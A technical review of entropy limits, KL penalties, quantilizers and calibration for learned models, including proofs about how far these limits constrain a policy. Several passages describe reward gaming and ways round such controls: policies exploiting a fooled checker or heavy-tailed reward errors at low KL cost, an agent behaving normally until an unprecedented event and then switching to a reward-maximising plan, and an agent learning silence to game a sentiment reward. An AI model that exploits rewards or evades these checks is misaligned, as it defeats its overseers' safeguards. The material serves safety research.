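# Limiting overconfident and runaway outputs in learned models with entropy limits, calibrated confidence and internal monitors

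## How a model's outputs go wrong and what can limit them

A learned model that answers questions, labels images or plays games assigns a probability to each possible output and uses those probabilities to choose one. Many failures show up in these probabilities. The model may put nearly all the probability on a wrong answer, on one stock way of answering, or on a repeat of the previous sentence, or it may spread the probability so thinly that the text stops making sense. Researchers have developed three kinds of technique to limit such failures: limits on the probabilities, estimates of how likely an answer is to be right, and monitors that read the network's internal values while it runs. These mostly address different failures, and a technique that helps with one can make another worse.

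### From scores to text

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes this as a chain of decisions. The model takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In the basic procedure, this cycle ends only when the draw produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

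Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Whoever runs the model can first divide the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 51%, 31% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding.

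An image classifier converts scores to probabilities once per image. It gives each label a score, answers with the highest-scoring label, and uses that label's probability as its confidence. A control policy does the conversion once per move. For example, the Atari-playing agents in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) use a softmax over the available actions. A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. A move in a game can have unpredictable results, but writing a token only makes the text one token longer, so (as Yang and colleagues point out) all the randomness comes from the model's own distribution.

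### Measures of spread, confidence and detection

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise, H = −Σ p ln p, measured in nats. With two options at 50/50, each has a surprise of 0.69, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 99/1, the likely option contributes 0.99 × 0.01 and the unlikely one 0.01 × 4.6, for a total of about 0.06 nats. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the average entropy over all token positions in a language model's responses as the entropy of its policy.

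KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved. With p for the new distribution and q for the old, it is Σ p ln(p/q), also in nats. The old distribution usually comes from the base policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If training moves a model from 50/50 to 99/1, the divergence is 0.64. The reverse move gives 1.61, because the new distribution puts half its weight on an outcome that had a probability of only 1%. A distribution can also move far without its entropy changing. A swap from 90/10 to 10/90 has a divergence of 1.76 but leaves the entropy at 0.33 nats.

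A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at confidence 0.9 and 60 of 100 right at confidence 0.6. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

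A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. AUROC measures separation as the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

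*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used AUROC because accuracy makes a detector look better than it is when bad cases are rare. If 2% of cases are bad, a detector that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate. But AUROC doesn't account for rarity either. The paper's detector for a handwritten-digit classifier's mistakes had an AUROC of 0.97, though only 1.7% of the classifier's answers were mistakes. The same detector scored 0.48 out of 1 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the share of alarms that are genuine.

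Activations are the numbers a network computes, layer by layer, between the input and the final scores. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether the answer it is writing is wrong. The simplest probe uses a weighted sum. If the activations are 2.0 and −1.0 and the learned weights are 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 1.1, which the logistic function (softmax for two options) converts to a 75% probability that the answer is wrong.

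### Training on answers a program can check

Entropy has become a practical concern for language models largely because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trainer takes a problem whose final answer a program can check, samples several responses from the model and marks each right or wrong. In GRPO, a widely used version, a response's advantage is its mark minus the group's average mark, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every token in responses with above-average marks and lowers it in the rest. Xu and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem. If two are right, each right response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight get the same mark, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The marks also don't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess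 gets the same mark as a sound solution.

### Five failures

A confident error is a wrong output to which the model assigns a high probability. Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, a digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, and the average was 66% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, with confidence well above accuracy. A 5-layer network of 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9%. They offer a partial explanation but don't claim to have shown cause. Once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing the probabilities higher. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

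Entropy collapse is a failure of training, though a collapsed model may well give right answers. Xu and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, during training with GRPO. Its entropy began at about 0.25, fell sharply in the first 50 steps and soon reached nearly zero. At that point the model produces nearly the same response every time it answers a given prompt. Near-identical responses tend to earn identical rewards, which leaves the model little to learn from. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes premature collapse as often associated with worse test performance, but this correlation doesn't show how much of the harm the collapse causes.

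Models can get stuck in repetition loops while generating text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive units of text appears at least 20 times. On problems from a school mathematics contest, with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in 4%. Whatever causes a loop, the model becomes more likely to continue the pattern as the text repeats.

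Incoherent text comes from too much randomness. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. Even if the tail held only 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage would have a 13% chance of avoiding it. Each bad token also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one.

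The remaining failure is behaviour unlike anything in training, usually because the input is unfamiliar too. Confidence is least dependable on such inputs, which is also when a user would most want to consult it. Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the available classes, which normally don't include "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, it picked a digit with an average probability of 91%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as test data moved away from the training data.

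### Why one setting cannot fix them all

Loops and incoherence lie at opposite ends of a scale of predictability. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods of choosing tokens. They recorded how often a passage ended in a phrase that repeated at least three times. They also computed perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token, so a low value means very predictable text.

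| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| All tokens, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| All tokens, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Human text falls in the middle, and nucleus sampling, the remedy Holtzman and colleagues proposed, gets close to it. The method keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%, and samples from those. The set shrinks when the model is confident and grows when many continuations are reasonable. Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2, which is now very old, but Pipis and colleagues still found more looping at low temperature in every open reasoning model they tested.

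A common remedy for collapse during training is an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping probability spread across many outputs. Yang and colleagues note that the bonus fails to prevent collapse if it is too small and causes excessive randomness if it is too large. The *Skywork* report found that results were sensitive to the size of the bonus, and therefore adjusted it during training.

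Token entropy does not identify confident errors, because a model can word the same false claim in many ways, with high entropy over the tokens and none over the claim. Low entropy is also sometimes appropriate, as after "two plus two equals", where the distribution should be narrow. A uniform limit is therefore crude, and recent work tries to make limits depend on context. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) deals with training on responses from an older version of the policy, where the trainer must cap how far the new probabilities may depart from the old. It argues that a fixed cap lets noise through where entropy is low and discards useful exploration where entropy is high, so its method scales the cap with entropy.

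### Where each technique acts

A designer can limit the model's output distribution during training or at generation. In training, the designer can add an entropy bonus, subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy, or cap the change from a single update. Stricter versions set a minimum entropy or a maximum divergence. At generation, temperature and nucleus sampling reshape the distribution before each draw. These methods take little compute, but they don't correct what the model has learned badly. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. At high temperature, the small models mostly stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

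A model can also learn to estimate its confidence during training, through a scoring rule that gives the highest average score when the model reports its true chance of being right. Alternatively, developers can correct the estimates after training. During generation, the surrounding system can use the estimates to weight several answers, stop early or withhold an answer. Better estimates don't reduce wrong answers unless the system has a rule like these for using them.

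An internal monitor uses a probe to read the model's activations as it runs and raise a flag, in principle before anything odd appears in the text. Another mechanism must then stop the output, sample a new one or alert a person, so how much a monitor prevents depends on that response as well as on its AUROC.

### Early history

These techniques began with small networks, well before today's language models. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) tried a training rule that also maximised entropy, and found that it did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Mnih and colleagues (2016) took up the idea by adding the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient β, to the training objective. They reported that this improved exploration because the agents were slower to settle on a poor fixed strategy.

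Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a repair for overconfident classifiers in 2017. It divides all the scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, and on the 110-layer network it cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. (The arithmetic is that of temperature in text generation, where it does change the output, because the software draws from the altered distribution.)

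Hendrycks and Gimpel's even simpler baseline flags an input as unfamiliar if the model's highest probability is low. Despite the 91% probability on noise, it told noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities. It did much worse when unfamiliar inputs were close to the training data. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC for spotting words from weblogs was only 0.61. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described the baseline five years later as hard to beat for general use.

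## What can be proved about limits on entropy and divergence

Training on rewards tends to narrow a policy. Researchers have worked out when this happens, how far one round of training can narrow the policy, and what is lost by keeping it broad. They have also proved results about limiting a policy's distance from a base policy, which developers do to keep a model close to behaviour that people trust. Almost all of these results depend on an assumption that real training violates in some way.

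### Why reward training lowers entropy

Each training step moves the model's parameters a short way in the direction that raises expected reward. There is also a direction that raises entropy fastest. If the two directions roughly agree, the step raises entropy, and if they oppose each other, it lowers it. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a formula that holds to first order, meaning for small steps. For a step of size α, the entropy of the next-token distribution changes by about

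ΔH ≈ −α · E[ A(a) · L(a′) · u(a)ᵀu(a′) ]

Here a and a′ are tokens drawn independently from the policy, and A is the advantage. L is a token's log-probability minus the average log-probability, so it is positive for likely tokens. The vector u(a) lists how strongly each parameter affects the log-probability of a. The product u(a)ᵀu(a′) measures how much a step that raises one token's log-probability also raises the other's.

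If raising one token left all others alone, and all tokens were equally easy to move, the formula would shrink to

ΔH ∝ −E[ A(a) · L(a) · π(a) ]

where π(a) is the token's probability. Entropy then falls when advantage and log-probability are positively correlated, with likely tokens counting most. Strictly, the simplification can't hold, because probabilities add up to 1 and raising one token must lower others. But Petrenko and colleagues derive an equivalent expression without it for a "tabular" policy, which keeps a separate adjustable score for every token in every context. A neural network shares its parameters among contexts, so for a language model the short formula is an approximation.

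Suppose a tabular policy gives "red" a probability of 70%, "green" 20% and "blue" 10%, so its entropy is 0.80 nats. The checker accepts one of the three and gives it a reward of 1. The advantage is the reward minus the average reward. Each contribution below is π² · A · L, where the second factor of π comes from taking the expectation.

| Token | Probability | L | Advantage if red is right | Contribution | Advantage if blue is right | Contribution |
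|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.445 | 0.3 | 0.0654 | −0.1 | −0.0218 |
| Green | 0.2 | −0.808 | −0.7 | 0.0226 | −0.1 | 0.0032 |
| Blue | 0.1 | −1.501 | −0.7 | 0.0105 | 0.9 | −0.0135 |
| Sum | | | | 0.0985 | | −0.0321 |

With a step size of 0.1, entropy falls by 0.0099 nats if red is right and rises by 0.0032 nats if blue is right. Recomputing the probabilities after the step gives the same figures. Rewarding an unlikely answer raises entropy at first, but if training keeps rewarding blue, blue becomes the likely token and entropy starts to fall.

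RLVR usually starts from a model that already leans towards right answers, so entropy mostly falls. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that if one response has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on that response. Without a counterweight in the training objective, this collapse is optimal even if the reward is perfect and the model has explored every possible response.

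An entropy bonus is one way to counteract falling entropy. Petrenko and colleagues prove that a bonus with coefficient β has the same effect as replacing the advantage A with A − βL, and that to first order this can only raise entropy. In the example, a coefficient of 0.68 exactly cancels the fall when red is right, but holding entropy steady when blue is right would take a coefficient of −0.22. No fixed coefficient works in both cases, which helps explain why trainers find the bonus hard to set and why Petrenko and colleagues adjust theirs during training.

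Randomness in the training samples can lower entropy too. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that trains on its own samples with the same reward for every response, so it has nothing to learn. Each batch still pushes the parameters in a random direction, although the average push is zero. If a 50/50 policy drifts to 60/40 or 40/60, its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls if entropy is concave along every possible step, meaning that its graph bends downwards. In a softmax over two options, entropy is concave in the scores only until the likelier option reaches about 82%, so the proof doesn't cover the final part of a collapse onto one option.

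Some of the fall in entropy is harmless. With ρ for the share of right responses, Huang and colleagues split the entropy over whole responses into

H = h(ρ) + ρ · H_right + (1 − ρ) · H_wrong

where h(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome alone, at most 0.69 nats. Suppose right responses have an entropy of 20 nats and wrong ones 60. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, the total falls from 48.6 to 32.6 nats, though the right solutions are as varied as before. Wrong responses did usually have several times the entropy of right ones in their tests. A falling entropy curve on its own therefore doesn't tell a trainer how much useful variety the model has lost.

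### What clipping guarantees

GRPO guards against large updates with clipping, which it takes from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The trainer samples a batch of responses from the current policy and may then make several updates with it. For each sampled token, it computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If training is raising the token's probability, the token stops contributing to the update once the ratio passes 1 + ε_high. If training is lowering it, the token stops contributing once the ratio drops below 1 − ε_low. A common value for both ε_low and ε_high is 0.2.

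If every ratio stays within the range, Petrenko and colleagues prove that

(1 − ε_low) · H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + ε_high) · H_old

The proof uses the cross-entropy −Σ p_new ln p_old, which is the average surprise of draws from the new policy, measured with the old policy's probabilities. It is at least H_new, because the difference between them is a KL divergence, which is never negative. It is at most (1 + ε_high) · H_old, because no new probability exceeds 1 + ε_high times the old one. Together these give the upper bound on H_new, and swapping the two policies gives the lower bound.

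With ε at 0.2, one round of training on a batch can remove at most 20% of the entropy. The bound resets with each batch, because the newly trained policy becomes the "old" policy, so clipping at best limits how fast a policy collapses. Ten rounds can reduce entropy to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting value, and thirty rounds to about 0.1%.

Even that speed limit depends on ratios staying in the range, and PPO doesn't enforce this. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its ratio is outside the range, but doesn't move the ratio back. At the first update on a fresh batch, all ratios equal 1, so clipping has no effect and a large step can move them out of the range. A 50/50 choice that becomes 90/10 in one step loses 53% of its entropy. Updates to other tokens can also change a token's ratio through the shared parameters after its own gradient has stopped. The software also checks only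 the tokens it sampled, while the proof requires the ratio of every token in the vocabulary to stay in the range.

DAPO and GSPO, two variants of the method, change the bounds. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2, so entropy has more room to grow but can still fall as far as before. GSPO clips a single ratio for the whole response, averaged over its tokens. Petrenko and colleagues calculate that, with its developers' recommended settings, GSPO's bound is tighter than DAPO's for responses under about 600 tokens. For a 4,000-token response, the same settings would allow entropy to fall to about 30% of its previous value in one round.

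Rounding can also change when the limits take effect. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, biases the measured ratio upwards. Tokens whose probability is rising therefore reach their limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling reach theirs too late. By their formula, the average bias is only about 0.002% for a token with a probability of 5%. The proof establishes the direction of the effect, but only experiments can show whether it matters.

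### The price of an entropy floor

A trainer can prevent collapse altogether by maximising expected reward subject to an entropy floor, H ≥ H_min. The standard method adds β · (H − H_min) to the objective and raises β until the policy meets the floor, so the constraint becomes an entropy bonus with an adjustable weight. This approach is part of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes entropy in the objective alongside reward. For a single choice, the best policy has probabilities proportional to exp(R/β), which is a softmax with rewards as the scores and β as the temperature.

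Suppose the entropy floor applies at every step, and only one of 100,000 tokens is acceptable at some step. To meet the floor, the policy must put some probability on the other tokens, and the total required is smallest when it is spread evenly. If the other tokens share 0.1% evenly, the entropy is 0.019 nats. A floor of 0.019 nats therefore forces at least a 0.1% chance of an unacceptable token at every such step. That floor is less than a tenth of the entropy at which the model of Xu and colleagues began training.

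If each step has a 0.1% chance of producing a stray token, the probability of at least one is 18% over 200 tokens and 86% over 2,000 (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). One stray token doesn't necessarily ruin an answer, since a model may recover from it.

Trainers can avoid much of this harm by setting the entropy floor on the average over all positions. A policy can meet an average of 0.25 nats with 2.5 nats at one position in ten, where many continuations are fine, and zero at the rest. Whether it does so depends on the rewards. Under the exp(R/β) rule, each of the 100,000 stray tokens must lower the expected reward by at least 18β to keep their total probability below 0.1%. If a stray token lowers the chance of a right final answer by 10 percentage points, β must be about 0.005 or less. Trainers can also leave some randomness in the policy and exclude unlikely tokens during generation, as nucleus sampling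 does.

### The KL penalty as a Bayesian update

An entropy bonus treats all tokens as equally good alternatives. As Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, point out, it amounts to a KL penalty that draws the policy towards a uniform distribution. Most trainers of language models who use a KL penalty put the base policy π₀ in the place of the uniform distribution, so that the penalty favours text the base policy might plausibly have written. They then maximise

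E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a whole response and r its reward. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence that x is a good response. The proof rewrites the objective as −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z. The last term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

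Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The update raises that 1% to 2.7% with β = 1, to 60% with β = 0.2, and to 99.6% with β = 0.1. A response that the base policy gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

Responses with equal rewards also keep their relative frequencies from the base policy. With right-or-wrong marks, the best policy under the penalty therefore doesn't collapse onto one right solution. This also gives some protection against a faulty checker. Suppose the base policy solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and writes a text that fools the checker once in a billion. The update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the trick remains one in 200 million of the accepted responses. Without the penalty, any split between honest solutions and the trick has the same expected reward. The protection disappears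 on problems that the base policy can't solve at all, because only the trick then earns the reward. With β = 0.05, the update multiplies the trick's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the trick makes up about a third of all responses.

The penalty also restrains learning that the trainer wants, and Petrenko and colleagues list several recent methods that drop or weaken it for that reason. Huang and colleagues propose a narrower version that penalises only changes in the relative frequencies of right responses, so accuracy can still rise. This version places no limit on the wrong responses. In both versions, "right" means whatever the checker accepts. The Bayesian reading likewise assumes that the reward is correct, and if it is wrong, the update moves the policy towards a wrong target.

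### Errors with heavy tails

How well the KL penalty works when the reward is wrong depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They study heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for any t > 0.

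Raising the probability of an action from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ produces a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats from the base policy. (The main term is 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.0138, and the slightly lower probability of all other actions subtracts 0.001.) This divergence doesn't depend on the reward. If the action has a mistaken reward of one million, the change raises average reward by about 1,000. A service that writes a million responses would then produce the action about a thousand times, where the base policy would probably never have produced it. A policy that chose the action half the time would have a divergence of 9.7 nats, so a limit on KL divergence is much better at preventing frequent departures from the base policy than rare ones.

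Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Such a policy raises the chance of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times ln(1/P), where P is the base policy's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises, whereas with an exponential tail ln(1/P) grows in proportion to t and the divergence does not vanish. If P is 1/t², for example, a threshold of one million gives an average gain of 100 at a divergence of about 0.002 nats. When the large rewards come from errors in the reward, the policy's true value can be no higher than the base policy's despite this gain.

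The penalty does work if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. A small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in measured reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the trainer relaxes the penalty. Optimizing for measured reward then finds good responses, along with some that score well because of errors.

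To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the networks that score responses in training from human preferences. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for that much divergence. But these were small reward models from 2023 and earlier, and light-tailed scores don't strictly rule out heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also think that independence probably fails in practice.

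The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, and training might not find them. It doesn't apply to a reward with an upper limit, such as the right-or-wrong mark in RLVR, because an action with a probability of 0.001 can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. A bounded reward can still be wrong, as with the fooled checker, but a single rare error can't outweigh everything else.

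### When the base policy is itself a guess

A KL limit would be a strong safeguard if the base policy were fully trustworthy, since at any finite divergence the new policy can't do what the base policy never does. In practice, the base policy is an imitator, a model that predicts what people would write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because the data don't rule it out. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But a policy that copies the imitator exactly, and so has zero divergence from it, has infinite divergence from the person.

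Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. Each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the demonstrator will follow a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if describing the event and the plan takes Δ extra bits, the counterpart keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.

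An agent under a KL limit can therefore behave normally until the event occurs and then switch to the plan. The imitator assigns the plan a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), so switching adds at most about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) to the divergence, however long the agent follows the plan. If Δ were 30, this would be at most about 21 nats, or an average of 0.01 nats per token over a 2,000-token text. The plan can be short to describe because "search for whatever maximises this reward" is a short program.

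More training data barely helps. As the dataset grows, the simplest event not yet in it takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No computer can run this imitator, which is a form of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. Cohen and colleagues accept this but argue that what goes wrong for an extremely careful, open-minded reasoner may also go wrong for learned models as they improve. They also tested whether part of the argument applies to a real model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, with the language model Mixtral-8x7B as both the student and the base policy. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for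 how positive the student's replies were. The network's design limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a total divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks. After a few silent turns, the base model also predicted more silence, so the agent used most of its budget at the start. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In longer chats with the same total budget, the agent was silent about as often or more often, although the divergence per token was lower. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is small.

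The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple patterns with little divergence from an imitator, even patterns that people rarely show. It doesn't test the claim about unprecedented events, and Cohen and colleagues say that it leaves open whether the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple. The reward was also crude, and silence scored fairly well under it.

Their alternative replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". A "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 20%, 5% and 0%, the action gets 0%. As long as the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the demonstrator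 is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator.

These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder as its probability of asking a human for help. Cohen's earlier work proves that requests become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a group of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important hypothesis.

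Rudner and colleagues found that, in simulated robot control, a neural network trained to imitate expert demonstrations became more certain of its predictions away from the demonstrations, when it should have become less certain. The KL penalty for departing from those predictions then becomes very large. For a policy whose actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 0.1 away from the network's, the divergence is 0.5 nats if the network's standard deviation is also 0.1, but 97 nats if it is 0.01. The larger penalty keeps the policy close to what may be a bad guess.

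The limit becomes too loose when the imitator is too uncertain in unfamiliar situations, and too strict there when the imitator is overconfident. Setting a minimum on the imitator's uncertainty would stop the explosion, but Rudner and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough, because the uncertainty needs to grow with distance from the demonstrations. They got better results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows in this way.

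### Quantilizers

KL divergence averages over actions, so rare actions add little to it. A quantilizer instead limits each action's probability separately. It ranks possible actions by estimated reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their probability under the base policy. With q at 1%, it picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of what the base policy would do. Cohen and colleagues describe the idea as closely related to KL limits and cite Taylor (2016) among those who have studied it.

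The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let Q be the quantilizer and c(a) any cost that is never negative:

1. Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action a, because the quantilizer either drops an action or scales up its probability by at most 1/q.
2. The expected cost is therefore Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a), which is 1/q times the base policy's expected cost.

If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q at 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 actions. This bound holds even if we don't know which actions are disastrous, and regardless of the size or pattern of errors in the estimated reward. An action with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ can't rise above 10⁻⁷, however wrong its estimated reward is.

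This quantilizer restricts rare behaviour more tightly than a KL limit does, even when both allow the same divergence from the base policy, here 4.6 nats (ln 100). Suppose the base policy shows a behaviour once in 22,000 conversations, the rarity that corresponds to Cohen and colleagues' 10-nat budget. A policy under a KL limit of 4.6 nats could show it in about 53% of conversations, while the quantilizer could show it in at most 0.45%.

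The bound assumes that the base policy's expected cost is low, a weakness the quantilizer shares with the KL penalty. If the base policy is an imitator that gives 1% probability to an action a person would never take, a quantilizer with q at 1% may take that action every time. The guarantee also covers only one choice, which can be a whole response or plan. If a system quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, so ten steps with q at 10% can raise the expected cost by a factor of up to ten billion. For whole responses, a simple equivalent is to generate n responses from the base policy and return the one with the highest score, which takes n times the computation. The chance of returning a given response is at most n times its base probability, so the expected cost is at most n times the base cost.

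A limit on harm doesn't ensure any benefit. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a policy that samples from the base policy's responses above a reward threshold. This policy is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. Making q very small then weakens the safety bound without improving on the base policy's average. If the tail of the errors is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising. The right choice of q therefore depends on how heavy the tail of the errors is, as does the success of the KL penalty.

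## What can be proved about confidence

A user who wants to know how likely a particular answer is to be right needs a confidence estimate, because limits on entropy and divergence only restrict how a model may spread its probability. Most theorems about such estimates concern incentives, in particular which scoring methods make the true probability the best number to state. Others give guarantees for estimates that developers correct after training, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

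### Scoring a stated probability

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is proper. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is

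p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower scores are better. The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

Some natural alternatives aren't proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than its square. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while claiming certainty gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

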